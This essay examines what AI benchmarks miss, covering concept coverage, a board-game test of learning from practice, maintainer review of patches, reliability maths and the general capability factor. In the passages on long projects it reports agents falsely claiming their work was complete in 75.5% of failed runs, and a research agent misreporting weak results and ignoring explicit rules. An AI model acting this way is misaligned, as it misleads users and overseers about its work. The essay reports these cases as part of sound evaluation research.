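The count of 314 is more informative than the paper's "underrepresented" label, which goes to the lowest tenth of the remaining concepts and so would apply to some concepts even in a well-balanced suite. The coverage scores were stable, with a standard deviation of only 0.025 when Bohacek and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, each time dropping a random fifth of the items. A dictionary from a different model, Gemma 2 2B, produced similar themes, though the individual concepts didn't match one to one.

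Stable coverage scores still don't show which abilities a suite tests, because a concept's presence in a question shows only what the question is about. Suppose the task in a GSM8K problem is to calculate how long four batches will take, given the baking time for one cake. The concept of cooking times would probably be active, but the problem tests arithmetic. Likewise, the high coverage of football doesn't mean the suite tests understanding of football, and the marker for a new conversation may reflect only how items begin.

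Bohacek and colleagues are explicit that activation isn't capability. For capability they use the benchmark's own marks, weighted by how active the concept was in each item:

performance on concept c = Σ (mark × activation of c) / Σ (activation of c)

This still doesn't isolate the ability. Cooking times and the addition sign were among Llama's worst concepts. The model may handle those badly, or they may appear in items that are hard for other reasons. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave adjusting for item difficulty to future work. They also found that the model was weak on a concept about adjusting image contrast, although it can process only text, and traced the concept to editing scripts, tutorials and descriptions of edited pictures.

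Absence is better evidence, at least for subject matter, because a suite that never mentions compliance rules can hardly test knowledge of them. When Bohacek and colleagues analysed SWE-bench with another model, Qwen3-4B, compilation and computer security were among its least covered concepts. The list of software projects behind SWE-bench confirms this gap, since none of the twelve is a compiler or a security tool.

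A concept's absence is weaker evidence of a testing gap when the concept is a behaviour, because the coverage formula uses the text the model receives, while a behaviour such as asking for more information appears in the reply. For example, a BBQ item whose correct answer is that nobody can tell tests whether the model notices missing information, which is close to one of the 314 absent concepts. The item can do this without mentioning the idea. A benchmark developer would have to check the items and the scoring rule before concluding that nothing tests the behaviour.

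The results partly support Burnell and colleagues, who reached a similar conclusion about metacognition in a different way. The support is only partial because talk about an AI's limits is loosely related to knowing when an answer is likely to be wrong. The method also can't detect a concept that the model doesn't represent, so an ability the model lacks completely may never appear on the list.

### Learning from experience in a board game

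A search for concepts would also miss learning on the job, because it is a change between one attempt and the next. Testing it requires repeated attempts at an unfamiliar task. The research organisation Epoch AI built a benchmark for this around Earthborne Rangers, a board game about exploring a wilderness. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. It is played almost entirely with cards, so weak vision shouldn't hold a model back, and it rewards long-term strategy and careful play from turn to turn. An experienced player needs two to four hours to complete the part the benchmark covers.

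A model normally plays that part ten times. It can score up to 21 objectives in each playthrough and has to discover what they are. The first eight playthroughs are for learning, and the published score is the better of the last two. The model has the rulebook, a tool for looking up cards, a map and a folder for notes. When the record of play grows too long, software compresses it into a summary, a step called compaction. The model's weights stay fixed, so it can retain what it learns only in the notes and summaries.

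A high final score could come from learning or from playing well at the start. To separate the two, Epoch AI also runs each model with only two playthroughs and tells it to score as highly as it can immediately:

learning score = best of the last two in a full run − best of two in a short run

If a model reaches 12 objectives after ten playthroughs and 9 in the short run, its learning score is 3.

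Epoch AI saw very little sign of learning when the benchmark launched in July. According to its *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly level over 30 playthroughs, far below the 20 objectives of an experienced human player. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored models from a year earlier, but only because they started from a higher level. A benchmark that allowed one attempt would have shown this progress without revealing the lack of learning.

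The models' play suggests why practice didn't help. In Earthborne Rangers, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while a random player loses 3.5 cards a round. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1, which left them fewer than eight rounds, and they didn't get better at avoiding damage. Models also experimented too little. There are 32 basic types of deck, yet every model Epoch AI charted used a single type for at least half of its exploratory games. A written strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so the models had trouble both working out good strategy and following it. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

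Generality Labs, an auditing firm that Epoch AI hired, praised the game but concluded only that the benchmark "may measure continual learning". It also concluded that the benchmark under-elicits this ability, meaning that the set-up keeps models from showing all of it. The auditors found contradictions and irrelevant anecdotes piling up in the models' notes and suggested making models reorganise them. Epoch AI declined because it regards keeping good notes as part of the ability it wants to measure. That is reasonable for measuring how a model learns without much help, but a low score then can't show what the same model would learn with better software around it.

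The July finding didn't last long. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to a report summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. Epoch AI banned the card in September because it made skills they wanted to measure, such as managing damage and travelling efficiently, largely unnecessary. Epoch AI accepted that the tactic was legitimate, and the best human player had used it too. There was also a case for keeping the card, since finding a powerful card through play is arguably a good example of learning. Several other leading models did about as well without the card, so Epoch AI thinks the older scores remain comparable.

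By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that, in the newest results, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The claim that models can't learn from practice in this game is now out of date.

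The human comparison is narrower than the one Burnell and colleagues propose. Epoch AI recruited 15 people with varying experience of the game from its benchmark makers' personal and professional networks, and two dropped out early. Because each person could play the game for the first time only once, Epoch AI also had to measure human learning differently, by comparing each person's first two playthroughs with their last two. People knew that the early playthroughs wouldn't count, which may have lowered their starting scores and exaggerated their improvement. If so, the models' learning is closer to human learning than the comparison suggests.

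Software settings also affect scores. In August, changing only the point at which compaction begins moved GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and Claude Fable 5's by 11.9, in opposite directions. Each shift equals more than two objectives and is about as large as most of the gains from practice in October. A ranking on this benchmark therefore partly reflects how well the software suits each model.

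Results from one game can't establish a general ability to learn, but some of the same behaviour appears in ARC-AGI-3, another benchmark built on games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model chose which notes to carry forward and tracked objects, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation it invented as it played. The case for a common ability would be stronger if the models that learn most in Earthborne Rangers also learn most in other games.

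Cost probably helps explain why so few tests measure learning. Epoch AI has halved the repeat runs in its larger experiments to make room for others, and has dropped its 18-playthrough runs, partly to save money. Since September it has also analysed learning scores internally instead of publishing them as charts, so its public leaderboard ranks models by final score. Suppose an old version of a model starts at 8 objectives and reaches 12 with practice, while a new version starts at 12 and stays there. The leaderboard would show 12 for both, so a customer who wanted a model that improves on the job couldn't see that the new version had stopped learning.

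## Qualities of real work that automatic grading misses

The board game Earthborne Rangers has a fixed list of objectives, so a model's score is a count. Much paid work has no such list. A task is verifiable if someone can check the result quickly and accurately, as with a sum or a program that has to produce a particular output. A task is open-ended if people need judgement to decide how good the result is, as with a legal brief, a short story or the choice of a research question. Most jobs include both kinds of task. A program can check that a report is under ten pages and that its totals add up, but a person has to judge whether the advice is sensible.

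### Why suites favour tasks a program can mark

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that automatic grading is objective, repeatable and cheap, but restricts an evaluation to tasks where success can be judged by measures chosen in advance.

Testing a model on real research costs far more than running a coding benchmark. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that coding benchmarks often cap a model's running costs at $1 to $10 per task. At that rate, a full run of SWE-bench Verified's 500 items costs at most $5,000. Kirgis and colleagues, who could afford two research projects, allowed an agent (a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself) $3,000 and six days for each. Five hundred such projects could cost $1.5 million, plus payment for the experts, who need days to review each one.

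Comparing versions is hard with only a few projects. If a model succeeds about half the time on 20 projects, the standard error of its score is about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 points on 500 items. The standard error of the difference between two versions is larger, about 16 points with 20 projects each, so the imaginary model's twelve-point loss in translation could easily be mistaken for chance.

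Human graders also disagree with one another. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tested its own reviewing in 2014 and 2021 by sending the same papers to two committees. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer comparing two versions of a model therefore has good reason to prefer a test that always gives the same answer the same mark.

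### Patches that pass the tests

Software is useful for studying what automatic grading misses because a program and a person can both judge the same work. SWE-bench Verified counts a fix as correct if the code passes the project's tests. In a real open-source project, a maintainer reads the proposed change, called a pull request (PR), and decides whether to merge it into the main code.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the two standards in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects: two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier.

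The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although every one had already gone into the real code. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks:

adjusted acceptance rate = share of the model's patches accepted / 0.68

A model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points below the models' adjusted test scores (standard error 2.7), compared with a gap of 35 points without the adjustment. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests, even after the adjustment for their own inconsistency.

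Some rejected patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, and some didn't properly fix the reported problem, which the tests were supposed to check. The mix of problems differed between models. The three models had almost the same number of patches that passed the tests, with 61 for GPT-5, 60 for Claude Opus 4 and 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-5 did much worse than the Anthropic models on code quality in the maintainers' feedback. If a fine-tuned model wrote messier code than its predecessor, automatic grading could miss the decline as long as the code still passed the tests.

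METR doesn't claim to have found a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review, and better prompting might fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally have. The newest model in the study is more than a year old. The patches were small, and the human solutions changed about 17 lines on average. An earlier METR study used 18 harder tasks, whose human solutions averaged more than 500 lines, but it covered one model and METR's own staff reviewed the work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports that agents perform substantially worse under holistic scoring.

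Automatic tests can also reject working solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that a programmer writes the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change, so they may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR checked for this by showing maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of 27 issues. People had already screened SWE-bench Verified for overly strict tests, so other coding benchmarks may have more of them.

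### Writing, office work and judgement

No test can establish that an essay is good, so evaluators usually ask people to compare two answers or to mark one answer against a list of criteria. A language model can do either job faster and more cheaply, but AI essay markers can be consistent and still biased.

OpenAI's GDPval (2025) tests models on 1,320 office tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals blindly compare a model's finished document, spreadsheet or presentation with one by a human expert. At the benchmark's launch in September 2025, graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of cases. Several generations of models have appeared since, so that figure is useful mainly as a baseline. OpenAI also built an automatic grader, which agreed with the human graders 66% of the time, only slightly less often than the human graders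 agreed with one another (71%).

Graders can reach different verdicts depending on the stage at which they see the work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes experiments, on models from 2024 and 2025, in which reviewers judged a language model's research ideas to be more novel than those of human researchers, though less feasible. When experts carried out the ideas, the advantage disappeared, and reviewers rated the finished human projects higher. A benchmark that graded only the proposals would have wrongly favoured the model's ideas. Immediate approval can also mislead, as when trial users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o.

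Another approach is to compare a model's judgement with that of experts. LMCA, a benchmark from the nonprofit Redwood Research, contains more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts score each argument, and a model's result depends on how closely its own scores match theirs. This measures part of an open-ended skill, but a model could grade arguments well and still be unable to think of a good one.

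METR recently added work of both kinds to its own evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Models also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers found none of them useful. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

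Human ratings can also reveal a decline that automatic marking would miss. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, cites Text Arena, a site where people compare models' answers side by side. Its ratings for creative writing have risen steadily at the frontier, apart from a brief and much-criticised drop with Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI has also admitted to a decline in writing with GPT-5.2, so two leading developers have released a model that writes worse than an earlier one. The ratings can't show why the writing got worse. Fine-tuning may have damaged the skill, or the model may have adopted a style that readers dislike.

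### Succeeding every time

A benchmark score is usually an average, and an average says little about whether a model will do the same job properly tomorrow. If a model succeeds with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it succeeds k times in a row is

P(k successes in a row) = pᵏ

A model that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. To raise that chance to 90%, it would need to succeed 98.7% of the time.

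Some benchmarks go the other way and credit the best of several attempts. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which produces a very different picture of the same model:

| Success rate per run | At least one success in eight runs | Eight successes in eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 92% |

The best attempt is the right measure for a mathematician who needs one correct proof and can check it, but someone who leaves an agent to pay invoices every morning needs the measure in the last column.

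Independence is a strong assumption, and real failures often cluster. Imagine two models that each average 90% on a set of ten tasks. One succeeds 90% of the time on every task. The other always succeeds on nine of them and always fails on the tenth. For a task picked at random, the chance of eight successes in a row is 43% with the first model and 90% with the second. The general formula averages over the tasks after raising each success rate to the power k:

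P(k successes on a random task) = (p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + p_Nᵏ) / N

Suppose two models each average 90% on ten tasks, but the first fails every task one time in ten, while the second always fails the same task and never fails the others. The second model is much easier to work with, because its users can learn to avoid that task. If fine-tuning turned the second model into the first, the average would stay at 90% and wouldn't show the regression. A developer who ran each task once couldn't tell the two models apart, so detecting this kind of loss requires running each task repeatedly.

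High reliability is also hard to measure. An agent would have to complete 299 independent runs without failing before a tester could be 95% confident that its success rate was at least 99%. METR reports the length of task at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time, but not 99%. It explains that a 99% figure would require many more tasks, all very short, and would be sensitive to broken ones. If one task in a hundred is broken, a perfect agent can look only 99% reliable. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which is plausible but still a guess.

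Data on agents at work suggest that success rates vary widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's internal figures from November. Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models). At a 79% success rate, an agent would get all of eight checks right only about 15% of the time if failures were independent.

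Pass-or-fail grading also misses whether an agent admits that it failed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study of ten models running in Claude Code, a program that lets a model work on software autonomously. Of 849 failed runs, 641 (75.5%) ended with a message that the work was complete. An agent that falsely reports success gets the same zero as one that reports its failure, though the false report can do the user far more harm. A new version of a model could therefore make false reports more often without any change in its score.

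### Projects that last for weeks

Longer projects give an agent more chances to make a mistake. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without one. But agents can notice errors and go back, especially when they have tests to run, so this calculation underestimates how often they succeed at projects with good feedback.

MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, provides evidence of this. In the task described in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a model has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The model's version must produce exactly the same output as the original on a set of tests, some of them hidden from the model. The 25 programs include command-line utilities, interpreters, and tools for bioinformatics, cryptography and compression. The public leaderboard uses the 15 medium and large programs, each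 in two programming languages, and Epoch AI runs each of the 30 resulting tasks three times.

When the benchmark launched in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56%, according to The Decoder, and no model could complete the most complex programs. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 finished one task in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI and METR roughly estimated that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same task. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and completed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Today's top models are newer than Opus 4.7, so the current best score is probably well above 56%.

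MirrorCode uses longer tasks but still marks them automatically. The original program is a complete specification, so the model never has to work out what a client wants. The marking also doesn't measure whether anyone could read or maintain the code, which was a common objection from METR's maintainers. A high score is good evidence that agents can sustain weeks' worth of well-specified engineering, but much weaker evidence that they can handle projects with vague goals.

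Kirgis and colleagues set an AI agent research projects that were both long and vague. They obtained two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS and gave the central question of each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, internet access and computing power. It did all of the engineering without help, but the original authors reviewed its two papers and firmly rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

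Kirgis and colleagues traced the failures through the agent's logs. The agent tested promising hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed direction afterwards, and finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. It also ignored explicit rules, including limits on paper length, so neither paper met the conference's technical requirements. This resembles the way the imaginary model stops following instructions in long conversations, which IFEval could hardly reveal because its prompts are short.

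The agent had also sent its drafts to AI reviewers, as instructed. The reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and they raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. But the sample contained no good papers, so this agreement between the AI reviewers and the human authors doesn't show that the AI reviewers can recognise one.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them and had their own preferred answers to the questions. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the original software is a less likely explanation. Both models are now behind the leading ones.

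The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, covers a wider range of work, with 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. Human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept each result. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the low score mainly shows how much the index differed from other benchmarks of the time, on which the same generation of models did well.

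### A widening gap or a time lag

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They point to the rejected papers, a study that Kapoor and Narayanan helped run. One likely cause of such a gap is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so developers can train hardest on the kinds of tasks that are easiest to test.

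Todd replies that people confuse being worse at a skill with improving slowly at it. On a benchmark of realistic legal work from the company Harvey, GPT-5.4 couldn't complete any task in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Models' scores on LMCA have also climbed steadily, and would match those of human experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend continued. Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills, but thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check.

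The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a gap in points and a lag in years are different quantities. Suppose scores on verifiable work are 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95 in successive years, and scores on open-ended work follow the same path two years later. The gap is 45 points in the third year (50 against 5), 60 in the fourth (80 against 20) and 45 again in the fifth (95 against 50), but the lag is always two years. Measurements from only the third and fourth years would show the gap widening, even though open-ended scores quadrupled over the same period.

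Neither side has strong evidence about the trend. The rejected papers come from a single point in time, so they can show that a gap exists but not that it is growing. In METR's maintainer study, acceptance rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the estimate was imprecise (standard error 5.5). The difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR counted only models that led the field on release. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that benchmark-based estimates of the length of task AI can complete with 80% success are 33 times what OpenAI measures in its own work and 41 times what Google does. However, those estimates are extrapolated from a general capability index, and the ratios partly reflect that method.

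A different weakness in Todd's evidence is that the examples lean towards open-ended work that is easier to check, because a skill appears in a benchmark only after someone has found a way to score it. The benchmark of research taste that Todd cites, for instance, measures how much computing power a model needs to reach a given result. Todd also takes the two legal scores from separate leaderboard pages, one labelled version 1, so a revision of the benchmark may account for some of the rise. METR's ratings of evaluation designs show progress within a year, and they avoid part of this problem because experts judged the work directly. According to Newsroom America, Matt Putz, who works on these measurements at METR, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

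## Whether one general capability makes the gaps unimportant

The benchmark-based estimates in Naam's comparison came from a general capability index, a single number that summarises a model's results on many tests. If a number like that also predicts how well models do at things nobody tested, the gaps in evaluation suites matter much less. The argument has four steps:

1. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.
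2. One general factor, a single statistical dimension along which scores rise and fall together, explains most of the differences between models.
3. Abilities that nobody tested therefore rise and fall with the tested ones.
4. A small suite is therefore enough.

The first two steps have good support. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics is therefore almost as good a guide to its rank in coding as to its rank on another mathematics test.

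Psychologists developed factor analysis to find a few hidden quantities that could account for correlations among human test scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) applied it to the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variation, and every benchmark was strongly related to it.

The best case for a small suite comes from *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which collects public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. The table has many blanks but is "effectively rank-2", meaning that two numbers for each model (u) and two for each benchmark (v) roughly reproduce the scores:

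score ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

A tester could run a few benchmarks, work out a new model's two numbers and predict its scores on the rest. The stated aim is to predict approximate scores, which is good enough for deciding which expensive tests to run, but not for noticing that a new version has lost a few points.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known single number is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the approach comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

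expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI and the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ, so a model with an ECI of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML.

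Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI.

The formula applies the third step of the argument by giving an expected score even on benchmarks a model was never run on. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares expected scores with actual ones for the original version of the method. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The formula was fitted using those same results, so the figure shows how well one number describes known scores, which is easier than predicting new ones.

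Epoch AI doesn't present the index as a complete description of a model. Its *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. Epoch AI also accepts that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which would make a model's ECI too high.

### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the index to see what one number leaves out. This finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component captured about half the variation and had a positive weight for every benchmark the paper lists. The true share may be lower, because Epoch AI filled in missing scores from the five most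 similar cases, which probably makes models look more uniform than they are.

The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tests in which agents operate software, and negative weights to tests of video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest scores on it were all Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

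The pattern has partly lasted. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models, including recent ones, still did better on software benchmarks than their general ECI would predict. Their shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking, since Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were both within one point of their general level.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and this didn't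 make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

### Models released years apart

A 2019 model will score lower than a 2025 model on almost any test. Suppose half the models in a sample are old and average 20 on each of two tests, while the other half are new and average 80. Within each half, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 5, and the two tests are uncorrelated. The correlation across the whole sample is still 0.97.

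Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own correlations, some of which come from as few as five models. METR's results on task length, for example, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Capability and release date are strongly linked. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds a rank correlation of 0.88 between them across 757 models, using its own capability scale.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested how much of the general factor release dates explain. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but only 19 models had results on all five of his core benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, the mathematics test MATH and the coding test HumanEval). Among those 19, the first component explained 90% of the variation, compared with the 40% to 60% typical of human test batteries. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time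 and analysed only how far each model was above or below the line. The first component still explained 77% of the variation, and the average correlation fell only from 0.82 to 0.71. Release dates therefore account for only part of the general factor in this sample.

Krakauer also thinks the factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four later ones. He links the decline to models specialised in reasoning, but accepts that four models are too few to confirm it. Recent models also get nearly full marks on some of these older tests, which leaves little variation to correlate.

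When Krakauer removed the first component from the five core benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24. He interprets this as specialisation beneath the general factor. The negative mean is weak evidence of this because the method almost guarantees it. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it leaves each model with five scores that add up to about zero. That alone makes the average correlation about −1/4.

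After accounting for general capability, MATH and GPQA scores remained positively correlated (0.59), as did GSM8K and HumanEval scores (0.53), while GSM8K and GPQA scores were strongly negatively correlated (−0.80). Among models with similar general capability, those that did better on hard science questions tended to do worse on grade-school word problems.

Another common cause could be size, since larger models tend to do better on most tests. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Ryan Kearns analysed 4,395 open models on 19 sets of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and logic tasks. Ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation explained by all the factors together. Larger models tended to score higher on it. Kearns then fitted a "structured capabilities model",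 which takes size into account and assumes an S-shaped relationship between ability and score. This gave two large factors, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the explained variation. Kearns concludes that the supposed general ability was mostly a stand-in for size.

A comparison in the thesis weakens that conclusion. Using the S-shaped curve without any information about size gave factors of 41% and 37%, almost the same result. The curve therefore seems to have split the dominant factor, with the adjustment for size adding little. The structured model also predicted held-out puzzles better on average, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.64). A simpler calculation in the thesis gives better evidence that size matters. Removing the part of each score that size predicts lowered the average correlation between puzzles from 0.64 to 0.48.

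Companies rarely publish the sizes of their leading models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds that, for these models, release date plays the role that size plays in older studies, and that computing power adds little once release date is accounted for.

### Abilities that every model has, or none has

Factor analysis uses differences between models, so it can't detect an ability on which they don't differ. If every model in a sample writes grammatical English 99% of the time, grammar will have almost no correlation with anything and won't appear as a factor. If fine-tuning then lowered one model to 80%, that would be the first sign that grammar could vary separately from other abilities. The same applies to an ability that every model lacks. In July 2026 the leading models barely improved with practice at Earthborne Rangers, so the differences between their scores gave almost no information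 about learning.

Adding people to the sample provides some of the missing variation. A four-axis version of the index, fitted in 2026, includes nine groups of human test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and little better than chance on questions like GPQA's, while many models show the opposite pattern. One number can't produce both patterns, and the one-number version with human baselines had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

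The new version rates each test-taker on four abilities: fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar abstract problems), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and performance on older question-answering tests. It predicts left-out scores much better than a single number does. The choice of exactly four is less certain. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and without extra assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. Even with those assumptions, four out of ten runs placed the human groups differently.

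One of the model's assumptions is that each new release in a family is better than the last unless the scores indicate otherwise. That's reasonable for tracking progress, but it makes regressions harder to detect when a new version has few scores, because the estimate will lean towards improvement.

### Tests that resemble one another

How strong a general factor looks also depends on which tests go into the analysis. In Krakauer's analysis of five benchmarks, all testing academic knowledge, mathematics or coding, the first component explained 90% of the variance. In Epoch AI's wider collection, it explained about half. The two analyses differ in other ways, but a narrow set of tests makes a single factor look stronger. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that its collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. It also notes that splitting one benchmark into two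 similar halves would in effect double its weight without adding any information about the models.

According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index has almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 to make a version for that field. The index also leaves out tests that rate models through head-to-head comparisons, because it needs scores between 0 and 1, so ratings like those that showed the dip in Claude Opus 4.8's creative writing can't affect a model's ECI. However, the index's set of benchmarks has become broader and now includes Earthborne Rangers and MirrorCode.

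Epoch AI suggests checking this directly by finding an unusual benchmark that models haven't trained on and seeing whether scores on it follow the general factor. Two projects have done something fairly close. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people: completing abstract patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens without repeating a search, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. This supports the general factor, since the tasks look very little like ordinary benchmark questions.

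Scores on one part of the new test, the picture version of the pattern task, had a correlation of only 0.09 with the standard average. With ten models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the true correlation could be anything from moderately negative to fairly strongly positive, but it's unlikely to be as high as 0.86.

*AGC-Bench* (2026) tests creativity on a larger sample. Its creativity score has a rank correlation of 0.55 with a reasoning test across 82 models and 0.62 with a knowledge benchmark across 57. Knowledge rank therefore accounts for about 38% of the variation in creativity rank (0.62 squared). A buyer who wanted a creative model would do better choosing by knowledge score than at random, but would often choose wrongly.

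### Differences between models and losses within one

Even a perfect correlation between models wouldn't rule out a loss in one of them. Suppose ten models score 50, 55, 60 and so on up to 95 on a tested ability, and each gets exactly the same score on an untested one, so the correlation is 1. A developer then fine-tunes the best model, and its score rises from 95 to 98 on the tested ability but falls from 95 to 80 on the untested one.

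Across all eleven models, the two abilities still have a correlation of about 0.94, and the first principal component would explain 97% of their variation. Predicting the new version's score on the untested ability from the original ten models would give 98, which is 18 points too high. The developer would think the model had gained three points on that ability when it had lost 15.

The reason is easier to see if a score has two parts:

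untested score = a + b × general factor + specific part

change in untested score = b × change in general factor + change in specific part

The constants a and b are the same for every model. A high correlation between models means that their specific parts differ much less than their general levels. It doesn't show how far fine-tuning can move one model's specific part. In the example, general levels span 45 points, so a 15-point loss can leave the correlation almost unchanged.

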